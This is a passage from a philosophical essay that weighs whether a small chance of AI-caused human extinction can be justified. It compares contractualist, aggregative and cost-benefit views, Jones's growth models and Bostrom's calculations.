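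Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of full health, for an expected value of 9.62. If he shoots at the other boxes, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of full health and is otherwise disfigured, for an expected value of 9.52. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change the answer.

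The answer also depends on the number of hostages. With 20, the same calculation supports saving the person in the ordinary box, and with 22 it supports letting that person die, although the injuries are the same. Rüger objects that this is the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. They could reply that every hostage would have chosen the shot at the ordinary box in advance. That reply is reasonable, but it is awkward to give to somebody you would have saved if you could have identified them.

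### One man's leg or one death among 40 million

The philosopher Michael Otsuka devised a series of cases that vary how likely it is that anyone will die. Steuwer discusses three of them and adds a fourth, Gas. In each case, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the US government acts. If the government stops it one way, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The other way spares Bob but endangers 40 million Californians. As far as anyone knows, each Californian then has a one-in-40-million chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is one.

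| Case | Danger to the Californians | Chance that anyone dies | Frick's ex ante view | Ex post view | Steuwer's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a certain genetic trait | 100% | Spare Bob | Spare California | Spare California |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks one person at random to kill | 100% | Spare Bob | Spare California | Spare Bob |
| Guns | Each person has a gun pointed at them with a separate one-in-40-million chance of firing | 63% | Spare Bob | Spare California | Spare Bob |
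| Gas | A gas has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing all 40 million | 1 in 40 million | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Spare Bob |

Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in both Dust and Wheel, because somebody in California would otherwise die. Guns is harder, since there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. Reibetanz Moreau would give full weight to an unknown victim's complaint only when the harm is certain. But then a wheel with even a tiny chance of sparing everyone would be acceptable, and Steuwer finds it implausible that such a small chance could make that difference. If we instead discount the complaint by the chance that nobody dies, the worst-off Californian in Guns has 63% of a complaint against death, which presumably still outweighs Bob's complaint against losing a leg.

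Gas has the same structure as an extinction risk. The worst-off Californian has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying, so their complaint is far weaker than Bob's. Treating Gas like Wheel because both have one expected death would require adding up 40 million tiny complaints. Steuwer argues that contractualists can't consistently do this while refusing to add up the disappointment of football fans when the technician Jones is suffering electric shocks.

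The philosopher Victor Tadros thinks it is worse if a death is certain. Suppose one policy will kill exactly one person, while another has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. Tadros prefers the second, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a situation in which somebody will definitely die. Steuwer replies that this makes the second death count for less than the first, although a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too. The reply seems right, because the last billion people to die in an extinction would each lose as much as one person killed by a factory.

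In Gas, each Californian's complaint is equally strong on the ex ante and ex post views. The same is true of a 5% risk of extinction, which gives everyone a complaint one-twentieth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Someone persuaded by the mine and the glass boxes to judge by outcomes therefore has reason to be stricter about pollution and traffic, but no new reason to accept a risk from AI.

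### Aircraft, vaccines and in-flight entertainment

Suikkanen reports the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford's objection that the ex post view seems to forbid aviation. Over enough years, aircraft will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground. That person loses far more than any one passenger would lose by taking the train, and contractualists can't add the passengers' losses together. Vaccines raise the same problem. Francis describes a vaccine against a serious but non-fatal disease that gives each of 100 million children a one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children would die, although every family might have good reason to accept the vaccine.

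Scanlon suggested that people may go ahead with activities that risk killing others if they take reasonable precautions. But someone killed by a well-maintained aircraft loses as much as someone killed by a neglected one, so if only outcomes matter, it is hard to see why precautions should weaken the victim's complaint.

Sune Holm and Aaron James have a better reply, which Suikkanen adopts. Aviation also saves lives, for instance by carrying patients and medicines. A ban would therefore kill people too, so people on both sides would have full complaints against death. This reply is a good defence of aviation or road transport as a whole, but not of their luxuries. Francis gives the example of in-flight entertainment systems, which account for perhaps 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity and kills 3.3 million people a year, making these systems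 kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet few people think airlines must therefore remove them.

Suikkanen's own solution is to let people complain about risks as well as injuries. He borrows an example from Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's life. Smith can complain that Jones endangered him even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also complain about being shot. In Frick's vaccine case, a child who dies has a stronger complaint about the outcome than one left with a paralysed leg. But the paralysed child lived under a policy that was certain to harm them, and Suikkanen thinks this can make their complaint stronger overall.

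How much it adds depends on how heavily we weigh the risk. Suikkanen points out that some version of the view will fit whatever verdicts turn out to be correct. That protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means we can't use it to work out how large a risk is acceptable until somebody supplies the weights. The view does remove one apparent advantage of AI. If developers launched a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone and nobody died, all 8 billion survivors could still complain, as Smith could.

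Steuwer thinks we should again judge by each person's prospects, but base them on real chances rather than on our uncertainty about who the victims are. In Dust, one Californian already has a trait that makes the dust fatal, and will certainly die if the government releases the dust. That person has a full complaint, even though nobody knows who they are. In Wheel, everyone has a real chance of survival until the wheel stops, so the victim is merely unlucky. On this view, a vaccine would be easier to justify if its fatal reactions were random than if they occurred only in people with a particular gene.

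To show that this difference matters, Steuwer describes a possibly untrue story about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Each pilot had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, the other half could have stayed at home, and each pilot's chance of survival would have risen to one in two. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been wrong even if nobody had known which planes lacked fuel, because some pilots would have taken off with no chance of returning.

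The distinction between doomed and unlucky victims is hard to apply in practice. People with weak hearts may be closer to doomed than unlucky when the air is dirty, but nobody knows how many pollution deaths fit that description. Rüger doubts that genuinely random events of the required kind exist, and if they don't, every victim was doomed from the start. With AI, the outcome might already be fixed when a system is launched, because the system either has dangerous goals or doesn't, so either everyone would be doomed or nobody would. But we couldn't identify anyone as certain to die, as we can with the Californian who has the genetic trait, so Steuwer's method does not obviously give anybody more than a 5% complaint.

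### The revolver and the box

Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that, on the ex post view, two risks with the same expected deaths can still differ morally. Suppose you must either pull the trigger of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet, aimed at somebody in front of you, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, you have a one-in-six chance of killing one person.

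Zameska thinks contractualists must destroy the box, because they owe a justification to actual people and know that the person in front of the gun exists. If they shoot to spare whoever might be in the box, and it turns out to be empty, they have endangered a real person without sparing anyone. If they destroy the box and someone was inside, they have at least chosen between two people with equally strong complaints.

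The argument becomes much less attractive if there is a one-in-six chance that the box contains 100 people, because contractualists still seem to have to destroy it. Zameska replies that contractualists already faced this problem because they refuse to add up complaints, but accepts that readers may take it as a reason to reject contractualism.

AI differs from the box, even though it probably has no victims, because the people it endangers certainly exist. For them, a 5% chance of extinction is like a 20-chamber revolver with one bullet, pointed at everyone at once. The box is more like a risk to people who may never be born. Zameska's argument therefore supports favouring the living over possible future people, but it gives no reason to discount the complaints of the living about AI.

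Zameska also suggests discounting a complaint only by the chance that there is somebody to make it. The person in the box would then have a sixth of a complaint against death, and the person facing the gun a full one. Everyone alive would also have a full complaint against an AI system with a 5% chance of causing extinction. But their complaint would be just as strong if the chance were one in a million, and a pedestrian would have a full complaint against every passing driver. Without some further discount, this version of the ex post view would forbid nearly everything.

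### Catastrophes and the complaints of future people

Curran discounts ex post complaints by probability, as Steuwer proposes, and shows how much this weakens complaints about catastrophes. Suppose each of 100 million people has a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. You can either protect them all with a cheap pill or cure Arthur, who already has the disease. If the risks are independent, the pill will save about 5,000 people. Their complaints are nearly as strong as Arthur's, and contractualists can usually save the larger number when complaints are equally strong.

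Now suppose that either everyone in the group gets the disease or nobody does. The pill still saves 5,000 lives on average, but each of the 100 million people now has a complaint 0.005% as strong as a complaint against death. None of these complaints is nearly as strong as Arthur's, so contractualists have to cure Arthur.

In a second paper, Curran imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would lower each person's risk by only one in 2 million. The ten patients have far stronger claims, whether we judge by prospects or outcomes.

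In both papers, Curran argues against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people can have complaints just as living people do, but says their claims to our help are still very weak, mainly because almost nothing we do now can reliably change what happens thousands of years from now.

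The complaints of living people about a dangerous AI system are different because these people are objecting to a danger that somebody imposes on them, not asking for help. Their expected loss is also much larger. A 5% risk shortens the expected life of a person with 40 years left by two years, while Curran's 0.005% risk shortens it by about 18 hours. Curran's argument gives a government little reason to dismiss a two-year loss merely because everyone would suffer it together.

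The ex post view's verdict also depends on how we group decisions. Curran's defence of disaster programmes relies on this, but the same reasoning works against AI developers. If each launch carried an independent 5% risk of extinction, 90 launches would make extinction about 99% likely. Everyone would therefore have an almost full complaint against death under a rule allowing such launches, although not under any single launch.

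Steuwer thinks this sensitivity is a reason to reject the ex post view. Suppose every Californian will lose a little finger because of polluted water unless officials add a chemical with an independent one-in-40-million chance of killing each person. If the state decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is about 1%. The ex post view could then forbid the state from using the chemical while allowing every county to use it, although each resident would face the same risk either way.

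### One certain death against everyone's life

Suppose a government must permit either a chemical that will kill exactly one person, though nobody knows who, or an AI system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The chemical's victim has a full complaint, while each person's complaint against the AI system is at most a twentieth as strong. On the ex post view, if different people's complaints are not added together, the government must permit the AI system and so accept 400 million expected deaths to avoid one.

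The result would be the same if the chance of extinction were 70%, because Curran accepts that a complaint against a 70% chance of death is weaker than one against certain death. Hardly anyone could believe this result. The ex ante view leads to a much more sensible answer, because each person's risk from the chemical is only one in 8 billion.

Supporters of the ex post view could say that complaints are only part of morality and that the number of lives sometimes matters too. Frick says something similar about a trapped miner. He would save the miner rather than reduce the risk to 100 others from 3% to 1%, but he would reduce the risk if there were a million others, because that would save about 20,000 lives. Rüger points out that ex post contractualists could give the same reply, but suspects that it would leave contractualism with little role. It would also undo the argument for AI, because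 if a large enough loss of life can override complaints, extinction surely can.

People who hold this view could also adopt Partial Aggregation, which counts a complaint only if it is at least a certain fraction as strong as the strongest one on the other side. Amy's case used a fiftieth as an illustrative cut-off. With that cut-off, complaints about a 5% chance of death would count against one certain death, and 8 billion of them would easily outweigh it. But complaints about a one-in-a-million chance would not count, so the government would still have to prefer an AI system with that chance of killing everyone, which means 8,000 expected deaths, to a chemical certain to kill one person.

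### Francis's answer

Francis tries to avoid this result without letting headaches outweigh a death. In one hypothetical case, you can either save 100 Texans who face certain death or protect 8 million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them will be killed. Protecting New York would save 800 lives on average, but the usual ex ante and ex post views favour saving the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is much weaker than each Texan's. Francis would protect New York instead.

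The argument begins with a different choice, in which a lottery will kill 800 of the New Yorkers at random and you can save either those 800 or one Californian. Francis thinks you should clearly save the 800. But each New Yorker again faces only a one-in-10,000 risk, so a risk that small must be able to count against certain death. Francis thinks that whether someone's claim counts should depend on what that person faces, not on whether others would die at the same time. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore also count when they would all die together, and 8 million such claims are enough to outweigh the Texans' claims.

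According to Francis, Steuwer would defend saving Ted, because Ted is certain to die otherwise, while each New Yorker has an excellent chance of surviving. Anyone who agrees with Steuwer can reject the rest of the argument, but must accept letting 800 people die to save one.

Francis also has to explain why small risks don't always override small benefits. If they did, it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, because the driver might hit a pedestrian. Francis solves this by separating three things that philosophers usually call the strength of a claim. A small risk of death adds to the total in proportion to its probability, so it adds only a little. It can always count against a certain death, because the worst that could happen is just as bad. But it can rule out other people's smaller claims only if the risk is large enough.

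A 5% chance of extinction takes two years off the expected life of someone with 40 years left. Under the illustrative cut-off of one-fiftieth, a benefit worth less than about two weeks of life to each user would not count against that risk, however many users there were. A one-in-a-million chance reduces expected life by 21 minutes, so any benefit worth more than about 25 seconds would count. Minor conveniences might therefore justify the one-in-a-million risk if enough people enjoyed them, but they could never justify the 5% risk.

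This view faces an objection. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless you let everyone in Texas have a migraine. Each Californian's risk is tiny, so on this view the migraines count, and with enough Texans you should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks no theory that limits adding up small harms should allow this. Francis replies that people already accept something similar with in-flight entertainment. They would probably object much more if making the screens killed a few known people with a rare allergy, so many of us seem to treat anonymous deaths differently.

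Steuwer describes another problem for views on which small risks of death always count. If you can save only one of two dying people, and one of them needs an ambulance that has a minute chance of killing a pedestrian, then on Francis's view that chance would settle whom you must save. Steuwer thinks it should not, just as sparing somebody a sore throat should not settle whose life you save.

This seems a much less serious problem than preferring a 5% chance of extinction to one anonymous death. But on Francis's view, certainty does not make deaths harder to justify when only deaths are at stake, so an AI system with a one-in-8-billion chance of killing everyone is as hard to justify as a chemical that is certain to kill one person.

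## The view that expected deaths decide the matter

Francis needs a careful theory about whose claims count in order to treat a tiny chance of extinction like one certain death. Other people reach the same conclusion without such a theory, because they would judge factories, vaccines, roads and AI in the same way. They estimate an activity's benefits and the deaths and other harms it will cause on average, and permit it if the benefits are larger. It doesn't matter to them whether the victims die separately or together, or whether anyone could have named them beforehand.

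| Activity | Expected deaths | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, one in a million | 8,000 | 320,000 |
| AI system, 1% | 80 million | 3.2 billion |
| Air pollution, one year | 7.9 million | about 120 million |
| Traffic, one year | 1.16 million | about 46 million |
| Vaccination since 1974 | 154 million prevented | about 9 billion gained |

A 1% chance of extinction is therefore about as bad as ten years of air pollution or 69 years of traffic. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths makes pollution look less bad, because most of its victims are old. If each of them loses 15 years, the 1% chance is as bad as 27 years of pollution.

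Expected deaths measure only the harms. Traffic also gets people to work and AI may cure diseases, so anyone who uses this method must accept that enough small benefits can outweigh a death.

### Lives for convenience

In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) begins with a case in which a vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Most people find this trade appalling. Norcross thinks the killing would be permissible if enough people had headaches, and that people who disagree already accept something very similar.

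His evidence is that hardly anyone thinks the government is obliged to impose a national speed limit of 50 mph, even though it would almost certainly save many American lives every year and its main drawback would be slower journeys. Those who do think so would have to consider 40 mph next, and then 30. Most people therefore accept some deaths for the sake of convenience.

Norcross looks for a difference that would make the headache trade wrong and the higher speed limit acceptable. One candidate is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher limit. He tests this with an imagined case in which accidents have killed almost everyone in New York and the governor wants the few survivors dead. He argues that dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city, so that nobody ever learned who the survivors were, would be just as wrong as having soldiers write down their names and shoot them.

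Another objection is that killing is worse than letting die. Norcross grants this for the sake of argument, but says that if killing is 100 times as bad, a larger number of headaches could still justify it. To rule the trade out completely, killing one person would have to be worse than letting any number die. He tests this by imagining a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if it detects anybody in Disneyland at noon. An absent-minded man has wandered in, and a marksman can stop the explosion only by shooting him. Shooting him can't be worse than letting everyone die, including him.

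Norcross discusses eight differences and rejects them all. But he examines most of them separately, and several might matter together. He also could have said more about each person's prospects. A higher speed limit could be in every driver's interest before anyone knows who will be killed in a crash, in which case it can be defended without adding up different people's gains.

Norcross's later argument, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), deals with prospects more directly. He first claims that one death is better than exposing 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, since about five of them would die. He then claims that exposing them to this risk is better than giving them all a day-long headache, since any of them would sensibly take such a risk by driving to a pharmacy to get rid of one. It follows that one death is better than 5 million headaches.

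Most people find both steps plausible, but the first rests on judging the risk by how many people will die, and the second on judging it by what each person would choose. A strict ex ante contractualist can reject the first step, and a strict ex post contractualist can reject the second. The first step is also less obvious if either all of the 5 million would die or none would, because then almost certainly nobody would die.

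Norcross's third argument is that enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough broken legs are worse than those mutilations, and so on down to headaches. The argument fails if sprained ankles, however many there are, never add up to anything worse than two broken legs. Enough sprains could then outweigh one broken leg, but no number could outweigh a thousand, and the chain would stop. But on that assumption the billionth sprain would hardly count, although it hurts as much as the first.

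### Deciding how much safety to buy

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the law professor Barbara Fried argues that nobody can regulate ordinary risks without adding up harms and benefits across people. Nearly every useful activity puts somebody at slight risk. A right not to be harmed therefore conflicts with everyone's freedom to act, and a workable rule has to trade one against the other.

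She gives the example of a city that wants to build a sports stadium. Each year, it would give 100,000 spectators $100 of enjoyment each, or $10 million in total. Falling materials will probably kill some passers-by during construction, and the number depends on how much the builders spend on safety.

| Spending on safety | Expected deaths | Cost of each further death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 | – |
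| $10 million | 2 | $4.5 million |
| $50 billion | 1 | about $50 billion |

No amount of money reduces the expected deaths to zero. Contractualists usually say that the project may go ahead if the builders take reasonable precautions. If reasonable precautions mean doing everything possible, the city would have to spend $50 billion and nobody would build anything. Fried asks how contractualists could instead settle on $10 million without comparing the money with the life it would save.

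US agencies value each death prevented at roughly $13 million. At that value, the city should spend the $10 million but not the $50 billion. The two remaining deaths would count as a loss of $26 million, or $36 million with the precautions included. People's enjoyment of the stadium would make up for that in under four years, leaving aside the other costs of building it.

Fried also objects to treating certain and uncertain deaths as different in kind. If 10 million people receive a flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million, each person's risk is tiny, but about ten people will die. Both descriptions apply to the same injections, so whether the injections are permissible shouldn't depend on which description we use.

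Fried accepts that people feel differently once they can see a victim. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a town lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Yet a driver who sees a pedestrian ahead must brake, even if the five patients in the ambulance will then die. Fried attributes the difference mainly to the horror of an immediate death. She thinks society can ignore the numbers in such cases because they are rare. A government deciding whether to permit an AI system is in the town's position rather than the driver's.

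Critics of aggregation have their own rules. A common one is that conduct is wrong if it seriously harms somebody and breaches a duty of care. Fried (2015) doubts that anyone can say how much care is due without some form of aggregation. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, replies that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, and that many US safety standards require more precaution than a plain comparison of costs and benefits would justify.

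Keating's examples show that a society can give extra weight to safety and still function. But a regulator who spends $30 million to prevent a death, and refuses to spend $50 billion, is still making a trade. Fried counts adding up benefits and harms with such weights as aggregation too. Her argument is therefore strong against people who refuse ever to trade one person's life against other people's benefits, but it doesn't show that expected deaths are the right thing to add up. Someone could accept her argument and still give extra weight to deaths that happen all at once.

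### Small harms that build up

The philosopher Greg Bognar defends cost-benefit analysis, the official version of this method, against contractualists who wanted to replace it after the COVID-19 pandemic. The contractualists argued that some harms are too minor to count when lives are at stake. On their view, if a lockdown protects old people from death, it doesn't matter how many others have to go without their morning coffee.

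Bognar asks what happens when minor harms recur. Suppose that without a lockdown, each old person risks losing 5 units of wellbeing by dying. With a lockdown, each young person runs a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years, perhaps because of missed schooling. These losses total 4.9 units, though each year's loss is only a fiftieth as bad as death and seems too small to count. Contractualists who ignore the yearly losses impose a nearly equal burden on more people, but counting them would allow small harms to outweigh deaths.

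Contractualists can fairly reply that they object only to adding up harms to different people, so they can add up 49 small losses within one life. Still, the example shows that they can't dismiss a benefit just because it is small on any one day. An AI assistant that saved somebody ten minutes a day for 40 years would save them about 101 days. That is a large benefit, though smaller than the 146 days of expected life that the same person would lose from a 1% risk of extinction.

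Bognar would use cost-benefit analysis only to find the policies with the lowest total costs. Among those, he would choose the one that restricts people's liberty least. This would favour the less restrictive of two AI policies with nearly equal total costs, but not a policy that was much more dangerous.

### Putting a price on a 1% risk

To compare deaths with money, governments use the value of a statistical life. Economists often derive it from wages. Suppose that workers earn an extra $1,300 a year for doing a job with an additional one-in-10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers receive $13 million between them and one of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is

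$1,300 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13 million

The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because the $13 million figure describes only how people trade small risks for money, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs each person $13, so a chemical or an AI system that poses such a risk is worth having if it gives the average person more than $13 in benefits. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth $130,000 per person. If everyone's life had the US value, a 1% risk to 8 billion people would cost about nine years of the world's economic output.

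Bognar notes that the studies behind that figure usually concern risks between one in a million and one in 10,000, so a 1% risk is at least 100 times larger than the risks people in them accepted. Few people could pay $130,000 to escape a 1% risk, and hardly anyone could pay $1.3 million to escape a 10% risk, so multiplying the figure exaggerates what people would pay to avoid a large risk. It also understates what they would demand to accept one. Someone who takes $1,300 for a one-in-10,000 risk would not take $13 million for certain death, because they wouldn't be alive to spend it.

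The value of a statistical life also depends on income and government practice. Bognar reports values of $2.1 to $2.4 million in Britain, at which a 1% risk of death is worth only about $22,000 per person. A government can avoid treating Americans as six times as valuable as Britons by counting expected deaths directly, but it then needs another way to compare deaths with benefits.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

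In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to ask how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual US rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

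At first, running the AI for another year costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and brings a gain of 10%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to further consumption. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the cost equals the gain and they should stop.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer, which economists represent with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption does them the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor. If it is 2 or 3, further gains soon do a rich person very little good.

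| γ | How long to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the AI were twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the loss would be 12% a year from the start, and people should never switch it on, whatever the value of γ. The decision is extremely sensitive to a probability that nobody knows, and Jones made up both danger levels for illustration.

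His second model has a single decision, whether to use AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, everyone may die at once. If they survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited immediately, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth taking in each case.

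| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, an average American's life is already six-sevenths as good as any amount of money could make it. Even somebody whose income would otherwise never rise should refuse a risk above one-seventh, or about 14%, in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones's limit is half that, 7.1%, because people will get richer even without AI.

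The same equations show that multiplying up from the value of a small risk understates the compensation needed for a large one. Compensating someone for a 1% chance of death takes 6.5% more consumption for the rest of their life, close to the 6% that multiplication gives. For a 10% chance, multiplication gives 60% more, but the person's consumption would have to triple, and above 14% no increase would be enough.

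Longer life is different, because an extra year remains valuable however rich people become. Jones (2025) said in a talk that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. This agrees with Bostrom's finding that longer lives can justify very large risks, although Jones's limits on acceptable risk are much lower. Most of these limits would be even lower if his calculation included the option of waiting for a safer system.

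Jones also assumes that the growth and the danger arrive at the same time. He has since questioned this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Growth may be slow to accelerate because it depends on automating nearly all the tasks that still need people, while a criminal could do great damage sooner by using AI to hack a virology laboratory. People might then face much of the risk years before getting most of the benefit.

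In a companion paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much it is worth spending on safety. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. He assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the total risk.

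Under these assumptions, the US should spend 15.8% of its output each year for the ten years on reducing the risk, which is more than $4 trillion a year. If the risk is 0.5%, it should spend 8.3%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best amount averaged more than 8%. It was zero in some cases, mainly when the danger was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

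Nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys, so no government should adopt 15.8% as its budget. But the result shows that a society that takes the aggregative view, counting only expected costs and benefits, may decide that a 1% risk is worth taking and still be spending far too little on reducing it. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% probability justifies "economically large and meaningful" action.

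### Deaths that come together

Suppose two people each face a 50% chance of death. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which of them dies, so exactly one does. In the second, it decides whether both die or neither does. Each lottery has one expected death, so someone who counts only expected deaths is indifferent between them, while someone averse to catastrophes prefers the first.

Catastrophe aversion conflicts with another attractive idea, that people should share risks equally. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, it seems fairer to spread the danger so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying. But this makes the worst outcome, in which both die, more likely. The chance that both die is one person's risk multiplied by the other's, which is zero when the risks are 100% and 0%, 9% when they are 90% and 10%, and 25% when both are 50%.

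The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that this conflict is general. Suppose a government ranks policies only by the probability of each possible number of deaths, and always prefers to share independent risks more equally. It must then prefer a gamble between few and many deaths to a guaranteed number in between, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

The proof depends on ignoring who dies. A government could toss a coin to choose one victim, as in the first lottery, which would share the risk equally and avoid a double death. But if only the number of deaths matters, tossing a coin is no better than naming the victim in advance. People who think the coin makes the choice fairer can avoid Keeney's conflict, but they can no longer judge policies by numbers of deaths alone.

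The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that we should judge final outcomes. If we knew which outcome was coming, we would evaluate it by how well each person fared, and he thinks our ignorance is no reason to use a different standard. He therefore thinks we should score each possible outcome, marking it down if it is unequal, and then average the scores.

For example, we might give 1 point if both people live and 0 if both die. If only one lives, the average is half a point, but we might reduce it to a quarter because the outcome is unequal. The first lottery is then certain to score a quarter, while the second scores a half on average. Anyone who dislikes unequal outcomes should prefer the lottery in which both may die. Schelling recommended the same choice to his family of flyers, though his reason was to avoid bereavement.

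It is reasonable to prefer an even chance that two people both die to the certain death of one of them, on the grounds that both then share the same fate. Applied to 8 billion people, this reasoning would mean preferring an even chance of extinction to the certain death of half of humanity, and few people would want a concern for equality to settle that choice.

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys on whether the public is especially averse to catastrophes and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. In a British study from the 1990s, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found that people would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the London Underground than one on the roads. The main reason seems to have been that passengers have little control over their safety, rather than that an Underground accident can kill many people at once.

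Some regulators have been more averse to catastrophes than the public has. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have tolerated a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills at least ten people, but only a one-in-10-million chance of one that kills at least 100. Under this rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times as rare. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the rule would allow a yearly chance of less than one in 10²², and nobody could demonstrate that a risk is that low.

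The surveys and the rule are of little use for judging extinction, because an accident that kills 100 people leaves behind families, a country and a next generation, and extinction would not.

### An exchange about two deals

Jones mentions this problem at the end of his first paper. In his models, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel the two should not be equivalent and might therefore accept less risk from AI than his figures suggest.

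In 2026 a commenter put a sharper version to Bostrom. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, superintelligence raises life expectancy even with up to about a 97% chance that it kills everybody, provided survivors live for 1,400 years. A footnote adds that the probability can also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. The commenter therefore imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. With 8 billion people, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life in total, slightly more than the 320 billion that everyone would have had otherwise.

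The commenter expected nearly everyone to find this deal horrifying, and argued that Bostrom's is even worse. If 97% of people die, the survivors can have children and carry on much of what people value, but nobody can if a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone fails. To remove other differences between the deals, the commenter suggested choosing the survivors by lot, so that everyone faced the same risk, and giving them every other benefit of superintelligence. If separating families seemed cruel, the lots could pick whole groups of relatives and friends.

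Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think Bostrom's gamble is at least as bad as the massacre. The commenter concluded that people could support the gamble only if they were entirely selfish or would support the massacre too.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He said the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise under certain assumptions, and that he had gone on to model other considerations, such as the declining value of additional years. He added that even those models leave out much that matters.

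He also gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the results are equally good or bad. Although drawing lots gives everyone the same chance, it produces extremely unequal outcomes, and some people object to such inequality in itself.

The commenter answered that the argument works at any level of risk. If R% is the risk that remains at the best launch date, the first deal is an R% chance that everyone dies, and the second is the certain death of R% of people. In Bostrom's model, if the danger starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, developers should launch when it reaches 32%, even though waiting a few decades would bring it close to zero. People have often killed a large part of a population so that others could prosper, and the commenter compared Bostrom's search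 for the ideal date to choosing the "best" time for an atrocity.

Bostrom's second reason is Fleurbaey's point about unequal outcomes, and it counts against the second deal. But it seems a weak defence of the first deal, where the inequality disappears only because nobody survives. His first reason depends on who launches the system. A government that fails to stop a company may merely be letting something happen, but the company is creating the danger, like a driver who jumps a bridge with passengers on board.

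The commenter's argument is strongest against people who count only expected deaths. If they find it monstrous to kill 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, they must say the same of a 32% chance of extinction. Someone who holds the ex post view can condemn the killing without condemning the risk, because the killing is certain to have victims, whose complaints count in full.

The commenter also suspected that Bostrom's model would justify delaying forever. If the best delay is three years today, it might still be three years next year, because the model counts only people alive at the time. This seems mistaken as long as safety research makes progress. In the model, the actual risk then falls while the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same, so after a year of waiting the best remaining delay is a year shorter.

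### No survivors and no later generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. The difference in deaths between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars mattered much more, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

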